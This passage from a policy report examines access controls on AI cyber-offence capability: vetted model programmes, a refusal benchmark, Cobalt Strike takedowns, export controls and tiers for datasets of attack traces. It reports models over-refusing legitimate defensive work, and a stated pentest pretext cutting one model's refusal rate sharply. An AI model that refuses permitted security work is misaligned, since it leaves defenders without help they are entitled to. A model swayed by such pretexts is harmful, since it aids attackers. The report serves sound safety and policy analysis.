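When investigators identified the models used in these attacks, they named general-purpose ones. The operator of the Cairn shop campaign apparently used DeepSeek and Claude Code. Yonhap's *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) links the bank attacks to Claude Code and versions of DeepSeek, GLM and Grok. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to whichever one the user chooses. The uplift in these cases therefore came from general-purpose models and the harnesses around them,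 as expected from Shahriar and colleagues' survey of research agents.

None of these accounts describes a model specially trained on red teamers' traces, but this is only limited evidence that criminals don't have one. Trend Micro doesn't know which models the CyberStrikeAI operator used, and the companies behind the general models may have included expert security work in their training data. A criminal who retrained an open-weight model on a private machine would also be much harder to identify than one who left a control panel open. The cases do show that a criminal can attack on a large scale without a specially trained model.

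Alias Robotics trains its model alias1 on practitioners' logs. Some sessions in those logs appear criminal, but Mayoral-Vilches doesn't show that any of them led to a break-in.

A specially trained model might not change the economics of a campaign like the one against online shops. If training doubled the agents' success rate at the same cost per attempt, the AI cost of each breach would fall from $50 to $25. That saving is small for a thief who expects to make hundreds of dollars per breach, though the same number of attempts would breach twice as many shops. Attackers would gain more if experts' traces taught agents the skills to break into targets that general agents can't yet breach, but no published experiment has tested this on a defended network.

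A criminal might also want such a model for secrecy. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service, and it banned their accounts. It could have done neither if they had run a model on their own machines, but a general open-weight model would also have given them that secrecy.

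## Restrictions on models and testing tools

A company that hosts a model can refuse a request, close an account, or offer the model only to people it has vetted. OpenAI and Anthropic do all three with their strongest hacking models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

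OpenAI started this programme in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. It has two levels. Daybreak Blue loosens the filters on several general models for defensive work, such as reviewing code or analysing malware. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development, and includes models that OpenAI trained for security. Every Red customer can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but the newer GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, keeps its ordinary safeguards under Blue.

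Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, they must be adults with a paid account, verify their identity and register a physical security key, so that a stolen password isn't enough to log in. Organisations must describe their security work and provide business details, and the person applying must show a government identity document. A commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval.

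Under OpenAI's contract terms, an organisation may use its access only for authorised work by its own staff, and may not share or sell it without written consent. The organisation must report any suspected misuse. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund and can ask for more documents at any time. OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls, but doesn't say in its overview of the programme what it records or for how long.

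OpenAI says it fixed a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and invited their owners to reapply. It doesn't say how many accounts the fault affected or whether anyone had misused them.

The two levels differ widely in the offensive work they allow. Blue helps defenders with defensive work but does almost nothing for a penetration tester. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reports how often its models completed requests for advanced offensive work. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

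The special training changed the model's willingness more consistently than its skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym and at judging the severity of new flaws. But Sol did better on ExploitBench at the standard turn limit and on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI thinks the specialised model lost marks on the latter because its reports were brief.

### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

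Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone with a suitable paid plan can use Fable. When Fable's filters flag a cybersecurity request, most applications send it to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations and researchers it has vetted.

This arrangement depends on the filters. Before the first Fable model came out, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters it considered adequate.

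Security workers can apply for looser safeguards on Mythos and several other models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October.

| Programme and level | Who can apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding and repairing flaws, responding to incidents |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development |
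| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

To get Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs one piece of evidence that Anthropic can check, such as an industry accreditation or credit for a recently discovered flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence needs at least two certified testers, a year of business registration and evidence of recent work. Applicants must also confirm that they run background checks and control their staff's devices. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

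Anthropic vets testers but doesn't inspect the approval for each test. It asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. If the library tester from the earlier example applied, Anthropic could establish that the tester was a real professional, but it would have no way of knowing that the third machine might belong to someone else.

Anthropic requires users of the programme to let it retain their data, though it exempts some organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the default retention period as 30 days. Automated systems look for misuse, and people can review what those systems flag. Retention creates a record that could expose a dishonest tester, but it also leaves clients' secrets with Anthropic. Anthropic is developing a version that keeps the data on infrastructure the customer controls.

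A firm that works for clients needs further approval. Usually, its own staff use the model and the client receives only a finished report. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also describes building Mythos into products that hospitals and utilities already use. Under the programme's current rules, customers of these products can't direct the model themselves or see its raw output.

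Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks. High demand has slowed the Red Team reviews, so a tester whose contract starts within days may not be able to wait.

### Whether models can separate analysis from misuse

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could help with harmless security requests and refuse dangerous ones. The researchers made three requests about each of 430 known vulnerabilities: to find and explain a flaw in the code, to demonstrate that the flaw was real, and to produce a complete attack.

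Saebo and colleagues counted requests for explanations as safe and requests for complete attacks as risky. Demonstrations were harder to classify, because some only crash a program while others are close to a usable attack. Three security experts rated each demonstration from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that would need less work to use in an attack. Saebo and colleagues treated ratings of 1 and 2 as safe, which gave them 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

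They checked the scale by giving two open-weight models a working demonstration and asking them for a complete attack. DeepSeek's model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks with demonstrations rated 4, compared with 15 without them. But two experts rating the same demonstration disagreed on whether it was safe or risky about 18% of the time.

The main score combines the share of safe requests a model helps with, c, and the share of risky requests it refuses, r:

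Q = c + r − 1

A model that refuses everything or refuses nothing scores 0, and one with perfect judgement scores 1. A crude rule that allows every explanation and refuses every demonstration and attack, without checking what the demonstration does, would score 0.733, because it would accept 430 of the 587 safe requests and refuse all the risky ones. None of the ten models beat that rule. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with 0.724.

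Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most restrictive of the five. The other two helped with some risky requests and were poor at choosing which to refuse. One of them, Opus 4.8, refused 93.0% of the less dangerous demonstrations but only 75.8% of the more dangerous ones.

The companies' filters caused 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, and the models themselves caused the rest. This is encouraging for approved testers because a company can loosen a filter for one customer without retraining the model. But filters can act too late. Saebo and colleagues found 12 cases in which Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already produced something that worked when the refusal came.

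Explaining the purpose of a request did little to help honest testers and sometimes helped liars a lot, which supports the view that a stated purpose is poor evidence. The researchers tried four plausible explanations, including an authorised penetration test, on 50 of the tasks. Opus 5.5 became less willing to help with safe requests with all four. GPT-5.6 Terra became less likely to refuse risky requests, and in the worst case its refusal rate fell from 54.5% to 20.8%.

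These tests used ordinary access, so they don't show how well the models serve approved customers. The scoring also assumes that models should refuse every request for a complete attack, although a penetration tester may have a client's permission to carry one out. The five strictest models have a perfect record on risky requests, but some of their refusals would be wrong for a tester with that permission.

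Such refusals do the most harm during an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face found that leading closed models refused to help with critical defensive work, and it switched to open-weight models that it ran itself, according to Saebo and colleagues. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders have met high refusal rates. Nobody seems to have measured how many hours defenders have lost to refusals, or how many flaws have gone unrepaired because of them.

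### The precedent of Cobalt Strike

Security companies tried selling attack tools only to vetted buyers long before language models existed. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that red teamers use to control machines after breaking into them. Its owner, Fortra, checks buyers and makes them accept restrictions on use. Criminals obtained older versions anyway, removed the licence protection and shared copies.

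The UK's National Crime Agency says that criminals have used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike since the mid-2010s and that these became their "go-to" tool for network intrusions. The product's training guides and videos, made for paying customers, let people with little skill use it. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked ransomware families associated with the copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Those attacks delayed test results and chemotherapy.

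On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Fortra, Microsoft and a healthcare security group to disrupt the servers that criminals used to run unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's security testing tool. The case rested partly on copyright claims. In June 2024 police in several countries, led by the National Crime Agency, targeted 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers. By the end of the week they and their partners had taken down 593, or 86%.

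In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies it could observe had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 internet domains. The average time between detecting a malicious server and taking it down had dropped to under a week in the US and under two weeks worldwide.

Even so, Cobalt Strike made up about half of the offensive security tools that Recorded Future detected on malicious servers in 2025, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. A steeper fall came later. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counts the servers that criminals use to control infected machines.

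| Servers detected | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 3,451 | 1,110 | −68% |
| Sliver | 1,904 | 3,008 | +58% |
| All types | 21,425 | 14,952 | −30% |

Sliver, a free, open-source testing tool, has replaced Cobalt Strike at the top of the list. Cobalt Strike lost 2,341 servers and Sliver gained 1,104, so even if every new Sliver server replaced a Cobalt Strike one, that would explain slightly less than half of Cobalt Strike's drop. Spamhaus doesn't know whether the takedowns or the criminals' own preferences caused the change. Criminal servers of all types also became less common over the same period, which makes it harder to attribute the drop to the takedowns.

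The campaign seems to have made pirated copies of one product, Cobalt Strike, less available and quicker to remove. These figures don't show that fewer hospitals suffered ransomware attacks as a result. The campaign also began years after criminals started using pirated copies, and it relied on Fortra owning the copyright and being able to prove that a copy was unlicensed. That basis for action is missing with open-source tools such as Sliver, which criminals can run without a stolen licence.

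Hosted AI models are easier to protect than Cobalt Strike was, because customers never receive a copy. If Anthropic closes an account, the user cannot keep using an old version of Mythos. Open-weight models are more like Sliver, since anyone can lawfully get a copy.

### Export controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls, covers some hacking tools, mainly products specially designed to create, deliver or control "intrusion software". Broadly, this means programs that get past a computer's defences to take its data or change how it runs. According to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, the US version of these controls doesn't cover intrusion software itself but does cover the technology for developing it.

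Security companies and researchers feared that an early version would stop them from sharing information about vulnerabilities across borders. In 2017 the member countries exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The US rules are still complicated enough that the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, published a long guide to them, *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022).

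These controls clearly cover tools such as Cobalt Strike. They fit general-purpose models poorly because such models aren't designed specifically for break-ins. A set of traces might count as controlled technology if someone could learn from it how to develop intrusion software, but most of the traces described so far show known vulnerabilities being exploited on practice machines. US export rules also generally exclude material that is already publicly available.

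The US government has applied export controls directly to models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The ban included foreigners living in the US, because US law can treat giving them access to controlled technology as an export. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

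American defenders therefore lost access under an order aimed at foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed a way to check users' nationality. Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026).

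On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored access to Fable worldwide. The order had covered only two named models from one company, and not harnesses, datasets or open-weight models, so a foreign criminal who lost access to Fable could have switched to DeepSeek immediately.

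China proposed its own controls on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would control the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already made public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt.

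The American order blocked access to hosted models, while the Chinese draft would still allow it. The draft could cover some agent technology as well as models, but it is unclear whether a private dataset of traces would count as one of the listed technologies. The exemption matters most for misuse, because the Chinese open-weight models that criminals already use would remain available. The draft would do little to keep a future model from criminals unless the controls applied to that model before its release.

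### What vetting can and can't achieve

Vetting works best against people who want a restricted hosted model but have no credible identity. They have to forge documents, deceive a reviewer or find an approved user willing to break the rules. Ordinary accounts are easier to obtain, and the UK's cyber agency found attackers using illicitly resold access in autumn 2026.

Physical keys and lists of approved internet addresses make it harder to resell an approved account, because the buyer needs more than a password. But an approved user could keep the key and run requests on the buyer's behalf. An intruder who took over a testing firm's computer might also be able to use the firm's access. OpenAI says on its application form that it doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

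The companies must therefore quickly notice misuse by customers they have already approved. The operator of the Cairn campaign attacked more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks, or nearly 60 a day. A monthly review of logs might identify such a customer but would come too late for most of the victims. Logs are also hard to interpret, since an authorised test and a break-in can look identical.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that other developers have collected outputs from the company's models to train their own. If a restricted model's skills can spread this way, closing an account doesn't recover the outputs its user has already collected.

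Vetting has no effect on open-weight models. The three tested in CyberDualEval each refused between zero and ten of the 1,290 requests and completed 59–64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on its tests. Restricting a new closed model may therefore delay criminals' access to similar abilities by several months, which helps if defenders repair their systems in the meantime.

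The rules also push some honest testers towards the same open-weight models. Freelancers can't apply as individuals for Red Team Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Red. A one-person company with neither an accreditation nor a credit for discovering a flaw can't qualify for Red Team Access either, because it would need two certified testers. A freelancer who switches to an open-weight model can keep working, but without a provider's oversight.

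## Access controls for datasets of expert traces

A company that hosts a model can monitor how customers use it and close their accounts. The owner of a dataset can't monitor or cut off its use once someone else has a copy, because that person can duplicate it, share it or train a model on it without contacting the owner again. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes the same point about high-risk biological data, which nobody can recall once it reaches the open web.

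Harm from these datasets is also slow to appear and hard to link to its source. Most traces can't hurt anyone until somebody trains a model on them, which may happen months later, and the model may show no sign of what it was trained on. (A client's log is an exception, because a criminal can use the passwords in it immediately.) The owner therefore has to make most of the safety decisions before releasing the first copy.

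Every additional copy adds risk. Suppose that each of n holders has the same chance q of leaking the data in a given year, and that the leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each holder of a dataset independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten holders and 63% with a hundred. Vetting recipients lowers the chance that each one leaks the data, and refusing some of them reduces the number of holders, but neither measure can recover a copy that has already leaked.

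### From open release to no release

Open release is appropriate for data that adds little to what is already public. Li and colleagues published KaliBench, whose 8,504 pairs of requests and commands were generated by a language model from the security tools' public manuals. Training on part of the dataset raised a small model's share of exactly correct commands from 19.7% to 32.2%. Giving the same model, without this training, the manuals for 20 tools, including the right one, raised its score to 67.2%, so the public manuals helped more than the dataset did.

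Click-through terms require the recipient to accept conditions before downloading. Hugging Face applies a stricter version to a medical model, whose users must agree to a health-data licence, share their contact details and provide a certificate from a training course. Such terms give the owner grounds to sue a company that breaks them, but they do little to stop a criminal, who can accept them under a false name.

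A vetted download adds a check on the person. MIMIC, a collection of detailed, de-identified hospital records, is open to researchers who complete a course on research with human subjects, get approval as users and sign an agreement. They can then work with the records in the cloud or download them. PhysioNet, which hosts the records, publishes the agreement. Researchers who sign it promise not to share access with anyone and to use the data only for lawful scientific research, and these duties continue after the agreement ends.

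Honest users can still break such an agreement by accident. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) says that sending the records to an outside company's model counts as sharing them. It strongly recommends running models locally, and says PhysioNet can't verify what outside services do with data. Developers of attack agents would face the same problem if they used a hosted model to clean up a confidential trace.

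The medical agreement would also need changes to suit attack traces. Under it, researchers who publish their results agree to share their code openly, which helps others check a medical finding but could make a working attack harness public. The agreement also has no rule about who may receive a model trained on the data, which is the main concern with traces.

In a secure facility, researchers analyze the data on the owner's computers instead of taking it away. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers, moved to this arrangement gradually. It says it sent files to researchers when it opened its data in 2012, launched a cloud platform in 2021, and by 2024 was releasing new data almost only on that platform.

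In April 2026, UK Biobank data that three academic institutions had obtained for research appeared for sale on a Chinese shopping site. UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, wrote in *A message to our participants* that the site's owner had removed the listings, that the data contained no names or addresses, and that UK Biobank had heard of no sales. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) states that the data had been taken off its cloud platform in breach of the researchers' contract. UK Biobank had relied partly on the platform's users to follow the export rules.

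UK Biobank then closed the platform to everyone, as Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reported on 23 April. UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP* set out a plan to reopen in stages from September. At first, researchers would be unable to download even their results. Staff would later check a limited number of results by hand, with software taking over by early 2027. UK Biobank extended every project by six months to make up for the disruption. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, one expert said the most important change was ending downloads of individual participants' data.

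Getting back copies that researchers have already downloaded is harder. UK Biobank says it must remove downloaded datasets from researchers "as far as possible", which will require confirmation and audits. Moran (2026), in *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach*, reports that it will ask for assurances that researchers have deleted the data from their own servers. Such assurances can't prove that no copy is left. The Next Web reports that an investigation in March had already found dozens of leaks of the data through GitHub.

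The strictest option is to keep the material private and publish only the findings. MLCommons, an industry consortium, tests how well AI models withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) publishes the scoring rules and overall results but withholds the attack prompts, templates and code. Authorised auditors can examine the full records under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has reviewed the attacks.

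Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. They considered how severe, widespread and reversible that harm would be, whether the material had a lawful use, and how skilled the likely attackers were. They also asked whether attackers mainly lacked information or physical resources. This last question matters for attack traces because a criminal with a computer and an open-weight model may need little except know-how.

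### Tiers for biological data

A dataset's owner can set different access controls for different parts of the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five levels by how much each type could help an AI model learn dangerous skills.

| Level | Who gets access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the vast majority of biological data) | Anyone | None required |
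| 1 | Users with managed access | Access logs, download limits, detection of unusual behaviour |
| 2 | People whose identity the holder has confirmed | The above, plus physical security keys and hidden marks that help trace a leak |
| 3 | People with approval for a particular use | The above, plus work inside a secure facility |
| 4 | People who pass screening in advance | The above, plus stricter identity checks and records of where data came from |

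The case for the scheme rests on experiments with biological models. Two models did worse on tasks involving certain viruses when their developers left out data on those viruses. Some of the paper's authors then trained one of the models on the missing type of data, and it improved. The second result makes control of the data more important, because anyone who has it can undo a developer's decision to leave it out.

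Bloomfield and colleagues present the levels as hypotheses that need testing. Some models already make useful predictions from types of data that the scheme treats as less dangerous, and the levels would need revision if that became common. The scheme covers only new data, because old data is already in circulation.

The levels would slow some urgent work. The 2026 post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* praises the proposal but suggests it would have restricted much of the early research on the virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Security data would need a similar exception, because defenders need details of a flaw most urgently when criminals are already using it.

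To keep decisions fair, Bloomfield and colleagues want objective rules, a neutral body to enforce them, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) also calls for a single tiered framework, to replace US agencies' incompatible data agreements. Both proposals concern biology, and attack traces differ from biological data in ways that affect how well tiers would work.

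Bloomfield and colleagues think data controls are promising partly because biological data is expensive and takes expertise to produce. Security traces are easier to replace. A developer can build a practice machine cheaply and let a language model attack it, so restricting access to human traces of the same task would achieve less. Security data can also go out of date. A trace that exploits one particular flaw is much less dangerous once everyone has installed the patch, so delaying its release may be enough, although the tester's way of searching for weaknesses doesn't go out of date.

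### The CAI Dataset's release terms

Alias Robotics limits the CAI Dataset, its archive of 230,935 session logs, to partner organisations and customers. Mayoral-Vilches names three planned subsets, CAI Dataset10, CAI Dataset1k and CAI Dataset200k, and says larger ones may follow. The numbers in the names seem to be record counts, although he also calls them an "audience-size" shorthand.

Slicing by size limits what a recipient can do. In the CTF-Dojo experiment, one model gained nothing from 100 traces but clearly improved with 486. If CAI records work similarly, ten would be useless for training and a thousand might be enough. But the company balances its slices by type of work and by country, so even a small slice should include offensive sessions. A scheme like the biological one would instead sort the sessions by danger, and might offer the defensive ones widely while keeping the rest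 under tighter control.

Mayoral-Vilches defends the release with three arguments. The first is that CAI's users were already producing these traces, so collecting them in one place "does not change the underlying capability surface". The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Before the company collected the traces, someone who wanted them would have had to get them from thousands of separate users. Now one customer account or one theft could yield 200,000 traces. The argument also conflicts with his reason for building the dataset, which is that a shortage of expert traces holds security models back. If the dataset relieves that shortage, it changes what people can build.

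His next argument, that restricted access makes casual misuse harder, is sounder. Someone who is merely curious can't download the archive, and a small-time criminal probably won't pose as a corporate customer to get it. A determined group might do that, or steal a copy from a customer with weak security. But the casual misusers whom the restrictions stop are also the people least able to train a model on 18 terabytes of logs.

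Mayoral-Vilches says the data is sold only to customers but describes no check on a buyer's identity, staff or security, and no limit on what a buyer may train or release. The company may put such conditions in its contracts, but it still has a financial incentive to approve buyers. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral body to enforce data rules because of conflicts like this. When OpenAI and Anthropic vet model users, they at least ask for evidence of security work.

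Recipients carry out the redaction themselves, so the secrets reach them first. This weakens the last argument, that redaction prevents the obvious leaks. The recommended procedure removes access keys, login tokens, email addresses, public internet addresses and CTF flags. Giving recipients the secrets is partly deliberate. Mayoral-Vilches explains that customers get the real names of exposed storage areas so that their software can search for those names and delete them. The company could run the same search before delivery.

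Redaction also misses less obvious sensitive details. Some bug-bounty programmes require researchers to label their traffic with their usernames, and users pasted these labels into their prompts. Deleting the field that identifies a session's user doesn't remove those names from the text. Redaction can also miss a weakness that a user described in ordinary words. The public paper lists the web addresses of several banks and telecom companies among the targets found in the logs.

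Redaction protects the people in the logs, but even perfect redaction would do almost nothing to prevent misuse of the skills, because a model can learn how to attack a server from a trace that contains no real names or passwords.

### What data controls can miss

Zhuo and colleagues doubt that controlling data can do much to limit those skills. They argue that a capable model can work out attacks without having seen examples, and that an agent with tools can look up whatever its training left out. A developer also has to find every dangerous example, while an attacker needs only one approach that sometimes works.

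This is a strong objection to filtering a general model's training data. It is weaker against restricting a specialised collection, where the question is how much the traces add to a model that already reasons well. If they add little, neither restricting nor releasing them does much good, because honest developers would gain little from them too. The objection also doesn't apply to client logs, because a model couldn't work out the library's passwords through general reasoning.

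Their own proposals focus on the trained agent. The first is staged release, in which developers test each version of a model on standard attack tasks and use its score to decide where it may run and who may use it. This depends on tests that are still hard for the best models, and a score means less for an open-weight model because users can keep improving it.

Zhuo and colleagues also want to confine attack agents to audited cyber ranges. These would copy real systems faithfully, have no route to the public internet and give each agent only the access it needs. A log that nobody can secretly alter would record every action. AISI's incident in July, when agents with open internet access acted against real people and organisations, supports the case for isolation. But the logs of a successful attack agent are detailed traces, and the range's owner would have to protect them as carefully as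 the agent itself.

Their most original proposal is to release only defensive models to the public. An attack agent that stays inside the range would find and confirm flaws there. Developers would turn its traces into suggested repairs and tests, and use these to train the defensive models to detect attacks, explain flaws and fix them.

This would direct the benefit to the maintainers who are struggling to repair flaws, but Zhuo and colleagues haven't tested whether defensive skills can be separated from offensive ones. They may be hard to separate, because a model that can explain a flaw well enough to fix it has done part of an attacker's work. An open-weight model has already worked out flaws in Firefox from the published repairs. Someone could also retrain a released defensive model to attack, and developers would need to measure how much easier that is than starting from an ordinary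 model.

### The debate over publishing techniques

Security professionals argued over whether to release attack tools long before anyone trained agents on their work. As Patrick Fussell of IBM describes the dispute, one side says that publishing the tools makes crime easier, while the other says that defenders need them too and that capable attackers will develop their own anyway. Both sides have evidence. State hackers adopted Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from Windows computers, almost immediately after its release. But many techniques became widely understood, and easier to detect, because one person described them, another built a tool and a third worked out how to spot it.

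Fussell has generally thought that sharing among professionals does more good than harm. He predicts a move towards private groups, though he expects basic teaching material to stay public. He sees costs in this move but also benefits: new techniques would work for longer, professionals would regain some of their lead over less skilled attackers, and defenders in trusted groups would learn about threats earlier than they do from public sources.

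When a technique works for longer, it helps red teamers whose clients have good defences, but it also means that defenders outside the group haven't learned to detect it. Fussell expects companies that build detection tools from public research to need more private partnerships. Small companies may struggle to get them.

Public descriptions of a technique also call for different treatment from private traces. An author can publish a short article that warns defenders about the technique and explains how to detect it, while withholding the complete record of an expert using it.

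### Three kinds of trace compared

There is no established standard for which access controls the owner of security traces should use. The comparison below is this report's own analysis, based on whether the material is already public, how easily someone could replace it, whom it could harm and how much it helps defenders.

| | Public CTF walkthrough | Lab trace with an expert's reasoning | Log of a client engagement |
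|---|---|---|---|
| Already available | Yes | No | No, and usually confidential |
| Replaceable | Easily | Probably for narrow tasks, less so for long attacks and decisions about scope | The techniques mostly are, the client's details are not |
| Harm to third parties | Little, since the target exists for practice | Indirect, through a model that attacks real systems | Direct, to the client and its staff and customers |
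| Value to defenders | Teaching and basic training | Possibly high, but nobody has measured it | High for the client, lower for everyone else |
| Suitable control | Open release | Vetted download or a secure facility | No release beyond the client and the tester |

Restricting public walkthroughs would achieve almost nothing, because copies are widespread and many models have probably been trained on them already. It would also take learning material away from newcomers. An owner should still check a large collection before releasing it, since a few walkthroughs may describe unpatched flaws in real products. Authors may also object to the use of their work for training, but that is a question of consent and should be handled separately from safety controls.

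Lab traces are the hardest case because they expose no client but could contain the skills that current agents lack. The best way to choose controls for them would be the comparison suggested earlier, between a model trained on machine-made traces and the same model trained on expert ones. If the expert traces raised the success rate on long attacks from 40% to 42%, letting vetted users download them would probably be cautious enough. If they raised it from 20% to 60%, the traces should stay in a secure facility. The owner would have to repeat the test as machine-made traces improve, and might be able to relax the controls over time.

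A serious drawback of keeping attack traces in a secure facility is that agents trained on them may have to stay there too. Bloomfield and colleagues would stop researchers from taking out the weights of models trained on the most dangerous material, because the weights can contain the information the facility is meant to protect. Applied to attack traces, that rule would prevent a hospital from running the finished agent on its own network, which is one of the main reasons to train a small agent. The facility could host the agent instead, but then the hospital would have to send its secrets outside. An owner could make exceptions for a few inspected organisations, but this would create more copies of the weights. Facilities with enough computing power for training are also expensive, so a freelance tester would need shared access.

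Parts of a lab trace could be public even if the rest is not. The library tester's decision to leave the third machine alone, and the reason for it, would help a developer build an agent that respects limits but would not help a criminal. Whoever holds the traces could publish a collection of such decisions after checking that the explanations don't reveal how to carry out an attack.

A client's log should stay with the client and the tester, under a contract that specifies when each must delete it. Repairing the flaws it records makes the log less dangerous but not harmless, because it may still contain the network's layout, the staff's habits and unchanged passwords. If other people could learn from the job, the tester can rebuild the situation on a practice machine with invented names and record a new trace there. The client should agree to this first, since an unusual system may be recognisable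 without its name.

The CAI Dataset appears to mix practice sessions with work on real systems, and its records don't reliably distinguish the two. Until someone sorts the sessions, the cautious choice is to treat the whole archive like its most sensitive part, which means not giving customers unredacted logs.
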